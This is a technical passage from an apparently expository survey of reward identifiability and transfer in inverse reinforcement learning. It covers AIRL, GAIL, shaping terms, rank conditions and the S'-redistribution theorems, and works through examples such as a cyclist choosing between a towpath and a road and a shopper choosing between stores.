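Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with a rank condition. They average the transition law over the demonstrator's policy to get a matrix P, where each entry is the probability of moving from one state to another when the demonstrator chooses the actions. The condition is rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They describe it as necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to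 a constant.

The two-state example contradicts the claim that the rank condition is sufficient. Both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). Its rank is 1, as required, but the reward with the wrong sign still fits. The cyclist's original commute also meets the condition.

The proof mistakenly treats b, the unknown vector of differences between the learned and true rewards, as zero. Averaging over the policy gives (γP − I)f = b, and Zhang and colleagues let γ approach 1. The rank condition then ensures that the equation has only constant solutions when b = 0. But b is the error they want to rule out, and nothing in the argument makes it zero. Any non-constant f satisfies the equation for some b. Averaging also discards the requirement that the expected potential be equal across actions, which was the only constraint on f.

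The rank condition establishes that the demonstrator, followed for long enough, always ends up in the same set of states. A state-only reward can be identifiable without that. Take the earlier example in which one action leads from S to G forever and the other leads to D forever, and add a third action that waits at S. The transitions are deterministic and all three states are linked, so the state-only reward is identified up to a constant. But the demonstrator can end up in either G or D, so the rank of P − I is only 1, one short of the requirement. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes the same rank condition and claims that adversarial IRL fails in environments that satisfy decomposability but not the rank condition. This example is such an environment, and its reward is still recoverable.

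Zhang and colleagues also argue that the condition nearly always holds in very large state spaces. Since P is usually unknown, they draw each of its rows uniformly at random from all probability distributions over next states. One singular value of P − I is exactly 0, and the others all approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones.) Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result, which they extend to environments with a limited number of obstacles. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training and not from the adversarial IRL framework.

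The result about random matrices doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerns the rank of P − I, while the relevant rank is that of the differences between the actions' transition matrices. If each action has its own random transition matrix, these differences have the required rank with probability one, for matrices of any size. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' experiments in random 16-state environments, where learning a state-only reward recovered the true reward even though the transitions were stochastic.

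Having more states, however, makes recovery harder in this model. Each action can lead to almost any state, so the expected potentials for different actions become nearly equal. They typically differ by about a third of the potential's standard deviation with 16 states, and by about 3% of it with 2,500 states. The observer would need to know the action probabilities very accurately to detect such small differences. Cao and colleagues point out, for the related problem of learning from two environments, that stable recovery depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little small errors in the data change the solution. Real environments are also far from this random model, since a robot usually moves only to nearby states.

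### Whether transferable rewards must be state-only

Fu and colleagues argue the converse in their Theorem 5.2. They conclude that if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled for all transition laws, it must depend only on the state. Their argument assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state.

This is false as stated. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only true reward makes it depend on the next state but leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every transition law.

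The theorem does hold for rewards of the form r'(s,a). If r' and r give the same soft-optimal policy under a transition law where all actions in a state have the same consequences, their difference is γ Σ T(s'|s)Φ(s') − Φ(s) for some Φ. This difference does not depend on the action, so r' must vary with the action exactly as r does. If r depends only on the state, then r' does too.

Under a deterministic law that satisfies decomposability, the remaining difference must be a constant. The argument doesn't require r to be state-only, so among state-action rewards, only the true reward and its shifts by a constant transfer to every transition law, even if the true reward includes penalties for actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a stronger result from their earlier work, that identification up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any full-dimensional set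 of laws (roughly, any set that includes small changes in every direction).

Learning a state-only reward helps because it rules out most shaping, but the learned reward can transfer to any new dynamics only if the true reward is also state-only. A designer who takes Theorem 5.2 as advice to learn state-only rewards will therefore go wrong whenever the demonstrator cares about effort, fuel or tolls.

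### Fixing the reward of an anchor action

If the reward includes penalties for actions, the learner needs another way to choose among its shaped versions. The simplest anchor policy from the previous section always takes one chosen action in each state, called the anchor, and the analyst assumes that action's reward. Hao and colleagues note that economists often use inaction or the status quo as the anchor and set its reward to zero or another known value.

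Once the anchor's reward is fixed, everything else follows. Let a₀ be the anchor in state s and g(s) its assumed reward. For a soft-optimal demonstrator log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and applying this to the anchor gives

V(s) = g(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a₀)V(s') − log π(a₀|s)

The only unknown is V, and the equation has exactly one solution. Adding log π(a|s) to V(s) gives the Q-value of each action, and subtracting the discounted expected next value, γ Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s'), from that Q-value gives the action's reward. Geng and colleagues (2020) based their IRL method, Deep PQR, on anchor actions. Van der Laan and colleagues extend the approach to anchor policies that mix several actions.

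Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for behaviour in the source environment, where every assumed g reproduces the demonstrations. But when the reward is transferred to new dynamics, assuming a particular g amounts to a factual claim about the demonstrator.

The cyclist's summer data, in which she takes the towpath on 70% of mornings, illustrate the difference. The junction and the office each offer only one action, so that action is the anchor. At home, the analyst can choose either route as the anchor. The table gives the rewards recovered under four assumptions and what a robot that always takes the best action under those rewards does in winter.

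| Assumed anchor rewards | Recovered: towpath | Recovered: road | Recovered: junction | Recovered: office | Winter choice | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towpath −1, junction −1, office 0 (true) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Road | 0 |
| Towpath 0, junction 0, office 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Road | 0 |
| Towpath 0, junction 0, office 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | Towpath | 1.67 |
| Road 0, junction 0, office 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Towpath | 1.67 |

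All four rewards predict the same 70% in summer. Assuming a value that is 1 too high in every state is harmless, because it only adds a constant. Assuming zero in every state is wrong, because she loses reward for time at home and at the junction but not at the office, and it sends the robot into the flood whichever route is the anchor.

Let e(s) be the error in the assumed anchor reward, and let w(s) be the discounted total of those errors for an agent that starts in s and always takes the anchor action. The recovered reward is then wrong by w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)w(s'), which is a shaping term averaged under the source dynamics. The recovered reward transfers to every transition law only if e is the same in all states. A rough anchor may be enough for a single target, though. If the analyst correctly assumes 0 for the office and the same penalty per step for the towpath and the junction, the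 robot still takes the road in winter for any assumed penalty above about 0.32.

An anchor is only as reliable as the evidence for its reward. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that domain knowledge may justify a reward of zero for an outside option, such as not buying anything. Hao and colleagues describe a way to measure the anchor in medicine. If a separate dataset records patients' outcomes under standard care, and those outcomes measure the same reward, the average outcome in each state gives the standard-care policy's average reward there, which can serve as the anchor.

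Estimation errors at the anchor also affect every other reward, because the method computes those rewards relative to it. Hao and colleagues compared two estimators in a sepsis simulator, with no treatment as the anchor action. Overall, the two were about equally accurate on the source value function, from which the reward is computed. But at the no-treatment action their mean squared errors were 489 and 122, and their errors in the recovered reward were 18.6 and 4.8, respectively. Both still reached the same regret in the target environment, 0.168.

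## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its separate shaping term

The identification results in the previous section assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's action probabilities and the transition law exactly. A robot that learns from recordings has only samples of both. When states are continuous, such as joint angles and speeds, it is also impossible to solve a system with one equation per state. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to apply their theorems using samples. AIRL learns a reward and a shaping term as separate functions, and the user discards the shaping term before using the reward under new dynamics.

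### The training loop

AIRL adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces imitations of real data while a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the originals. In AIRL the real data are the expert's transitions, and the generator is a policy π. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run π in the source environment and record its transitions.
2. Fit the discriminator D, by logistic regression, to estimate the probability that a transition came from the expert and not from π.
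3. Give each transition the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive wherever D exceeds one half.
4. Update π on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)]

Step 2 trains only the score f, because π(a|s) comes from the current policy. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f) / π(a|s), so the reward in step 3 equals f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus entropy, which is the soft-optimal problem with f as the reward.

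The cyclist's first choice each morning illustrates the loop. Suppose she takes the towpath 70% of the time and π starts at 50%. The best discriminator gives the towpath 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58 and the road 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38. The rewards are then log(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34 and log(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.51, so the update makes π more likely to take the towpath. Once π also takes it 70% of the time, both rewards are 0 and D is 0.5 for both routes.

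The earlier GAN-guided cost learning (GAN-GCL) applied the discriminator to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues implemented it and found that it overfitted, failing on all but the simplest of their imitation tasks. The log-odds of a trajectory are a sum of terms f − log π, one per step, and AIRL keeps a single term. Kang cautions that this is a surrogate for an exact classifier of single transitions, which would have to account for every time and history that could produce a given transition. Using a single term is justified because the discriminator's gradient then has the same form as the one in maximum causal entropy IRL.

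### What an unrestricted score learns

If f can be any function of state and action, it converges to the soft advantage. At the optimum π matches the expert's policy π_E, so no classifier can separate the two sets of transitions and D = 1/2. Then exp f = π_E(a|s), or

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Retraining on this score therefore only copies the expert. As Kang points out, economists estimate these same log-probabilities directly from choice data, so adversarial training adds no information about the reward.

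Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses almost the same training loop, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier. The optimal discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π measure how often the expert and the policy visit each state and take each action there. When the two match, D is 0.5 everywhere. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5, but f has to cancel π to produce that value, so f still contains the expert's preferences. GAIL has no such component, so a reward computed from its final discriminator is constant and ranks all policies equally.

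Stopping GAIL early doesn't help much, because the discriminator then measures how the expert differs from the policy at that point in training. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that visit frequencies depend on the transition law, so a reward built from the ratio of those frequencies still depends on the source dynamics when it is used in the target environment. A GAIL user can transfer the policy but has no reward worth using for retraining.

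### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to restrict the score to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Both g and h are learned in step 2, in the hope that h will absorb all the shaping and leave g as the true reward.

Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, each action has one certain outcome s', and training reaches the optimum exactly. The score then equals the soft advantage:

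g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Write Δ = h − V for the error in the shaping term and δ = g − r for the error in the reward. The equation becomes

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible transition from s to s'. As in the proof of Theorem 5.1, Δ must be equal at all successors of a state, and decomposability then makes it a constant c. Substituting it back gives δ = (1 − γ)c. Hence

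h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

Fu and colleagues proved that both functions are correct up to constants, and Kang worked out how the two constants are related.

The example with S, G and D can be solved by hand. Let the demonstrator also have the option of waiting at S. Her soft value at S is then about 9.49, and her log-probabilities there are −0.49 for a (to G), −9.49 for b (to D) and −0.95 for waiting. At G and D she has one action each, with log-probability 0. Setting f equal to these numbers gives five equations:

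- g(G) − 0.1h(G) = 0
- g(D) − 0.1h(D) = 0
- g(S) + 0.9h(G) − h(S) = −0.49
- g(S) + 0.9h(D) − h(S) = −9.49
- g(S) − 0.1h(S) = −0.95

The third and fourth give h(G) − h(D) = 10. Setting h(D) = 0 fixes the free constant, so h is 9.49 at S and 10 at G. Then g is 0 at S, 1 at G and 0 at D, which is the true reward. After the swap of outcomes that made the advantage fail, a robot using g takes b, the correct action.

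### When the derivation breaks down

Under stochastic dynamics, the target log π_E(a|s) doesn't depend on which next state occurs, but γh(s') generally does. The two can agree only if h has the same value at every next state the action can lead to.

In the cyclist's commute this is achievable, but it produces the wrong reward. The score for the towpath has to be −0.36 whether she reaches the office or flooding forces her back home, so h must be the same at the office and at home. Setting both to 0 gives a g of −0.36 at home, −0.93 at the junction and 0 at the office, where the true rewards are −1, −1 and 0. This g reproduces her 70% in summer. In winter the robot still goes by road under this g, but the values are close, at −1.20 for the road and −1.28 for the towpath. If the towpath were passable on three mornings in ten instead of two, the robot would take it and have a regret of 0.80.

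Often no choice of g and h fits. If every action could lead to every state, h would have to be constant, and g(s) alone would have to equal the log-probabilities of all the actions at once. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang shows that even if f is right on average, recovering the reward still requires a condition on the transitions, the same one that determines whether a state-only reward is identifiable. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) uses a learned model of the dynamics in the shaping term. Replacing h(s') with its predicted average makes the optimum reachable, up to errors in the model, but by Kang's analysis, recovering the reward still requires the same condition on the transitions.

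**Rewards that also see actions.** If g may depend on the action, then in a deterministic environment any h whatever fits the demonstrations, paired with

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

With h = 0, g is the advantage again, so the separate shaping term doesn't disentangle the reward from the dynamics unless g is restricted to depend only on the state. Papers sometimes overlook this. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) writes the reward term as g(s,a) and still calls it disentangled. It adopts AIRL's plain state-action form as its baseline, on the grounds that the shaping term needs the actual next state, which is infeasible to obtain in many offline or partially observed problems.

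In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) object to the restriction because rewards for walking robots normally include a penalty for large actions. Their alternative lets the reward depend on actions and ties the shaping term to "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. This picks out one reward from the many that fit, but the derivation above implies that it is the true one only if empowerment differs from the expert's value function by a constant. There is no general reason why it should, since an expert may value a dead end that contains the goal, even though empowerment is low there.

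**Gaps in the demonstrations.** The equations hold only for transitions the data cover. In the example with S, G and D, the demonstrator takes b about once in 13,200 choices, so a realistic set of recordings would never show D. Early versions of the policy will try b, and the discriminator will learn that the expert doesn't. How much it lowers the reward for D depends on the network and the length of training. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) gives this as a limitation of AIRL, whose reward may not generalise to states unlike those in the demonstrations.

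A related problem arises with states that no transition leads to. Without the option of waiting, S is only ever a starting point, so the data determine g(S) − h(S) but not g(S). If g(S) is learned as 5 and the target environment allows waiting, staying at S forever has a learned value of 50, compared with 14 for going to G. The robot will therefore stay, with a regret of 9.

AIRL's derivation assumes that rewards continue indefinitely. Simulators often end an episode when a robot falls or reaches its goal, which amounts to a reward of zero for all later steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) found that this distorts AIRL. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the untrained policy's transitions apart from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

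GAIL has a stronger form of the same bias. One common version of its reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it encourages the agent to stay in the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example where the expert walks from one state to a second and then to the goal. A policy that steps back once before finishing gets a discounted return of about 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route. They also warn that a reward with a fixed sign can solve some tasks without any demonstrations, so a good score is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the task.

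The unknown constant in g also matters when episodes end early. Adding 2 to the cyclist's true reward gives 1 at home, 1 at the junction and 2 at the office. If the robot's episode ends on arrival and it never receives the office reward, the road is worth 1.90 and the towpath 1.10, so the robot takes the slower route even in summer. Kostrikov and colleagues add an explicit end state and learn its reward like any other. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this doesn't handle tasks with several kinds of ending, because a robot that completes its task and one that crashes enter the same end state.

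### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In each, they trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL algorithm, and used the reward it learned to train a new policy under changed dynamics.

The smallest setting used the random 16-state environments described earlier, where the state-only version recovered the true reward but the state-action version did not. These environments were small enough to compute the soft-optimal policy exactly with soft value iteration, so errors in policy training could not affect the result.

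In the second setting, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left, and in the test the opening was on the right. The third setting used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reports that the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move than the others.

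The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied without retraining | No reward reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
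| Training on the true reward | Not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scored nearly as well as the true reward. Agents trained with the other methods kept heading for the old opening. The state-action reward did slightly worse than copying GAIL's policy, as expected of a reward that mostly encodes the old route. GAN-GCL scored badly even with a state-only reward, because it had already failed to learn the original task.

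The ant result is more mixed. State-only AIRL was the only method that got the damaged ant moving forwards. The ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. But its score was only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved. If the true reward included the usual penalty for large actions, a state-only reward could not have matched it, though the table doesn't show how much of the gap came from that mismatch and how much from imperfect training.

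Some details of the set-up make it harder to credit the shaping term alone. In the continuous tasks, g was a linear function, while h was a two-layer neural network. Making g linear is a strong extra restriction on the reward that the theorem does not use. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator against policy samples from the previous 20 iterations. They explain that the reward otherwise tends to "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. *f-IRL* also notes that the number of demonstrations used for the ant result is unknown.

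The Half-Cheetah loss mentioned in the previous section comes from separate tests, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change of dynamics.

| Task | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | Expert | Random policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 | −654.5 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 | −108.1 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 | −11.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 | −988.4 |

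On Half-Cheetah, the restriction removed about a third of the improvement over random behaviour. A designer in 2018 therefore had to choose between the version that imitated best and the one that transferred. These scores come from one early implementation, and later implementations got different scores on the same maze and ant tasks.

### Later changes to the algorithm

AIRL as published is on-policy, so each update needs fresh experience from the current policy, and training takes many environment steps. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL, which has the same problem, can need 25 million steps. They switched to off-policy training, which reuses old experience from a replay buffer, and cut the number of steps by a factor of about 10 on average.

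For a transferable reward, the buffer creates a complication. The discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, while its formula still contains the current π. Its best score becomes

f = log π + log(expert frequency / buffer frequency)

Even when π has become the expert's policy, this equals log π_E only if the buffer's old experience also matches the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues, who were not trying to recover a reward, could correct for the mismatch by reweighting the samples, but found that imitation worked well without reweighting.

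Arnob brought off-policy training to AIRL, using soft actor-critic (SAC) and a learned reward for the end state. He also changed what the policy optimises. Of the four combinations he tried, the best imitation came from a state-only g with the policy trained directly on g instead of on f − log π. This suggests that the loss on Half-Cheetah may come from the training procedure as much as from the state-only restriction, although he compared them on only one task with one random seed. This setup also trains the policy on the same function that the user will later transfer. Even so, the reward worked only erratically in the altered maze and failed on the disabled ant.

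Zhang and colleagues instead recommend learning the reward in the source environment with an on-policy method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and using SAC only to train the new policy in the target. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes the same combination. In both sets of tests, rewards learned with SAC inside AIRL transferred poorly, and the mismatch in the buffer is one possible reason.

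*oIRL* (2020) divides the policy into options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps, such as one for walking to a doorway and another for walking from there to the goal. Each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. The loss for each transition also includes the discounted losses of the steps that follow, which the algorithm estimates by simulating short continuations.

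*oIRL* concludes from its convergence analysis that each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, which may differ between options. A shared constant would be harmless, but if the constants differ, retraining a robot on these rewards creates an incentive to choose the option with the largest constant, whatever the task. The experiments in *oIRL* don't test this, because they move the trained policy to the new environment without retraining it on the learned rewards.

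## Why one demonstrator in one environment cannot guarantee transfer

AIRL can guarantee a transferable reward only if the user requires beforehand that the reward depend only on the state. A better algorithm or more recordings would not remove the need for some restriction of this kind, because even an observer who knows the demonstrator's action probabilities and the transition law exactly will find several rewards that fit equally well but lead to different behavior once the dynamics change.

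### Moving reward between outcomes

Take an action that leads to one of two next states, each with probability 0.5. Add x to the reward for the first outcome and subtract x from the reward for the second. The expected reward changes by 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, so the Q-values stay the same, and so does any behaviour that depends on them. This is S'-redistribution, which sent the robot courier to the flooded towpath earlier. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it formally: two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ by S'-redistribution under T if, for every state and action,

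Σ T(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ T(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s'), summing over s'

If the probabilities in the target environment are 0.8 and 0.2, the same change adds 0.8x − 0.2x = 0.6x to the action's expected reward. The demonstrations put no limit on x. If the action is 3 worse than the best alternative, x = 6 adds 3.6 and makes it look best. Similarly, a large negative x makes a good action look bad.

A deterministic source environment has the same problem. If the action always led to the first outcome there, the reward for the second outcome never affected the demonstrator's choices and can be any number y. If the second outcome occurs 20% of the time in the target environment, it adds 0.2y to the action's expected reward.

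Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source, the ground is slippery, so a robot that moves right lands with equal probability on the square to the right or the square just above or below that one. The other three moves slip in the same way. In the target, the robot never slips. Two rewards can have the same averages in the source, 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down, but be opposites in the target. The first could give 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. The second could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right in the source still averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, but in the target a robot maximizing the second reward would move left.

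### The transfer theorems

Skalse and colleagues (2022) generalize this result. They show that for any true reward, any two transition laws, and any function L(s,a), there is a reward that is equivalent to the true one by S'-redistribution in the source and whose expected value in the target is L(s,a) for every state-action pair where the two laws differ.

The proof treats each state and action separately. Let p and q be the probabilities of the next states under the old and new dynamics, c the true expected reward in the source, L any expected reward chosen for the target, and R the list of rewards for the possible next states. R has to satisfy two linear equations, p·R = c and q·R = L. If p and q differ, they can't be multiples of each other, because both sum to 1, so a solution always exists. The paper concludes that if the dynamics differ in enough states, the learned reward is essentially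 unconstrained in the target.

Skalse and Abate later showed (Theorem 52) that if the source and target laws differ at even one state, demonstrations can't guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies in the target as the true one. This holds for every model of the demonstrator in which S'-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. When an action's outcome probabilities have changed, a large enough L makes the action optimal in the target if it wasn't already, and a low enough L makes it suboptimal if it was optimal.

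Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, the three standard models, all meet the theorem's condition. So does anything else an observer could compute from Q-values, because Q-values depend on the reward only through its average over next states.

Theorem 53 shows how wrong the learned reward can be. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the target the same way and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite ways. For any observed behaviour, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a distance arbitrarily close to 1. The proof takes a reward d that averages to zero for every action in the source but favours some policies over others in the target. If a reward r fits the demonstrations, so does r + αd for every number α. A large positive α makes r + αd rank policies in the target nearly as d does, and a large negative α nearly reverses that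 ranking.

Theorem 54 concerns a change in the discount factor from γ to γ' under fixed transitions. It excludes only environments where actions never affect the next state, since there the agent can't trade a sooner reward for a later one. For the proof, let the true reward be zero everywhere and let the learned reward be pure shaping, with a potential of X at one state and 0 elsewhere. In the target, the learned reward gives a policy the value

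X[(γ − γ')n − p]

where n is the discounted number of times the policy enters that state and p is the probability of starting there. If γ' = γ, n drops out and all policies tie, as they should. Otherwise the robot seeks the state out or avoids it, depending on the sign of X, although the true reward is indifferent. Theorem 55 adds that here too the compatible rewards can be almost opposites.

Some other kinds of data, such as comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, avoid the problem with transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons can determine the reward of every transition possible in the source. This assumes unlimited data and people who compare by total reward, with errors of the Boltzmann form. A cyclist's choice of route depends only on the average reward over dry and flooded rides, but her comparison of a dry ride with a flooded one gives information about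 each outcome.

### The subspace left open for state-action rewards

If the learned reward cannot depend on the next state, S'-redistribution by itself cannot change it. But Skalse and Abate point out that shaping and redistribution can still change it in combination, which produces the averaged shaping described in earlier sections.

Linear algebra gives a compact description of this ambiguity. Treat a state-action reward as a list of |S||A| numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Let E be the matrix that copies a function v of states to every action, so (Ev)(s,a) = v(s). Let P be the matrix that averages v over next states, so (Pv)(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s'). (This P has a row for each state and action, unlike the policy-averaged matrix in Zhang and colleagues' rank condition.) The rewards that can be written as (E − γP)v form a subspace,

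U_P = im(E − γP)

where "im" stands for image, the set of everything the matrix can produce. Setting v = −Φ gives averaged shaping with potential Φ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the identification result in this form. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with an unrestricted state-action reward r, the feasible reward set is r + U_P.

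The subspace has one dimension per state because different functions of states give different rewards. If two functions gave the same reward, their difference v would satisfy v(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s') for every state and action. The largest absolute value of v would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if v is zero. One dimension, the constant rewards, is harmless. That leaves two potentially harmful dimensions for the cyclist's three states and 35 for a grid with 36 squares.

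Exact transfer to a new law P' requires the error in the learned reward, r̂ − r, to lie in both U_P and U_P'. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that only a constant error meets this requirement for every law in a neighbourhood of the source law, however small the neighbourhood. They did so by finding two nearby laws such that only constant errors are harmless under both.

The remainder formula gives a shorter derivation. The error has the form (E − γP)v. In a state s with at least two actions, we change the outcomes of just one action, a, by moving a small probability ε from a next state x to another state y. The remainder is then γε[v(y) − v(x)] for taking a in s, and zero everywhere else. A bonus or penalty on a single action can't be a shaping term, because a policy that avoids the action never receives it. For the learned reward to transfer exactly, v(y) must therefore equal v(x).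 Repeating the argument for every y shows that v must be constant, so the error must be constant too.

So small changes to the transition law for one action in one state are enough to rule out everything but constants. The argument can start from any law in the target set, so it also covers full-dimensional sets far from the source. With more than one state, U_P has more than one dimension, so one soft-optimal demonstrator cannot meet the requirement unless the observer restricts the reward.

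Suppose instead that the designer knows the target dynamics in advance and needs the reward to work only there. The feasible set includes log π, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, and retraining on it with the same entropy weight reproduces π under any dynamics. If all feasible rewards give the same soft-optimal policy in the target, that policy must therefore be π. As long as the states and actions stay the same, the demonstrations determine the target policy only when copying the demonstrator would have been correct anyway.

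Kalouptsidi and colleagues, whose 2021 study uses the economists' version of this model, show that one can check whether the answer is settled using the transition data. In their formulation the rewards of an anchor action J are free, and they determine the rewards of any other action a through the matrix

(I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

where P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a. When only the transitions change, the free rewards drop out of the prediction if this matrix stays the same for every action. Few changes of practical interest do that.

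U_P is also a best case, because other features of the demonstrator can enlarge the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. A soft-optimal agent takes the second action 88% of the time. If a safety rule caps this at 75%, the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time, and any reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10 or more fits that behaviour. An observer who doesn't know about the rule will infer a gap of 1.10. A robot that uses this reward where the rule doesn't apply will take the second action 75% of the time instead of 88%.

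### Worst cases and restricted rewards

The theorems prove that a bad reward exists in the feasible set, but not that an algorithm will return it. The bad reward may also have to be extreme. If the two outcome probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.501 and 0.499, S'-redistribution adds only 0.002x to the action's expected reward, so x has to be 500 to shift it by 1. Skalse and Abate remark that the lack of a guarantee may seem surprising when the dynamics are nearly identical. There is no guarantee because the demonstrations don't limit the size of the rewards, as with the potential Φ. Later work uses this observation to derive approximate guarantees.

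Skalse and Abate also discuss probabilistic guarantees in place of worst-case ones. If the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse, and the learner prefers simple or sparse rewards, the learned reward could be close to the true one with high probability. The theorems don't rule this out, but it works only if the learner's preference suits the true reward, and preferences that look reasonable can fail.

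In the cyclist example, the true reward for setting out on the towpath is −1, whether she reaches the office (90% of the time in summer) or floods force her home (10%). Suppose the rest of the reward is correct and, among the pairs of outcome rewards that average −1 in summer, the learner picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares. It assigns about −1.10 to reaching the office and −0.12 to being flooded, because a large negative reward on a rare outcome does little to bring the average to −1. In winter, when floods come four mornings in five, the average is only −0.32. The robot then values the towpath at −1.13 and the road at −1.90, so it takes the towpath, with a regret of 1.67. Penalizing differences between the outcome rewards would have given the correct −1 for both, but it would be wrong for a courier who is paid only on delivery.

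Restricting the reward to a smaller class is more reliable if the class contains the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as time spent or distance travelled. If no such reward except zero lies in U_P, the demonstrations determine the true reward exactly. Anyone who knows the transition law can check this condition by computing a matrix rank. For instance, if an observer knows that the cyclist's reward is some multiple w of the time she spends away from the office, only w is unknown. Her summer odds of 70 to 30 give w = −1 per ten-minute step, and the reward works in winter. State-only rewards are another such class, subject to the conditions given earlier. Demonstrations in a second environment can also help, because the error must then lie in both environments' subspaces.

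### Changes for which the data settle the answer

The argument from log π depended on the set of actions staying the same. Removing an action is a safe change for every potential, yet copying the demonstrator isn't the right response to it.

For example, a shopper goes to store A on 60% of trips and to store B on 40%. In store A she buys her usual brand 90% of the time and another brand 10% of the time, and then the trip ends. Store A then stops selling her usual brand. If she is soft-optimal with γ = 0.9, any feasible reward predicts the same response, so we can use the simplest, log π. The only remaining purchase in store A has a reward of log 0.1 ≈ −2.30, while the value of being in store B is still 0. The log-odds of choosing A become log(0.6/0.4) + 0.9 × (−2.30) ≈ −1.67, so she now goes to A on about 16% of trips. Behaviour cloning would still predict 60%.

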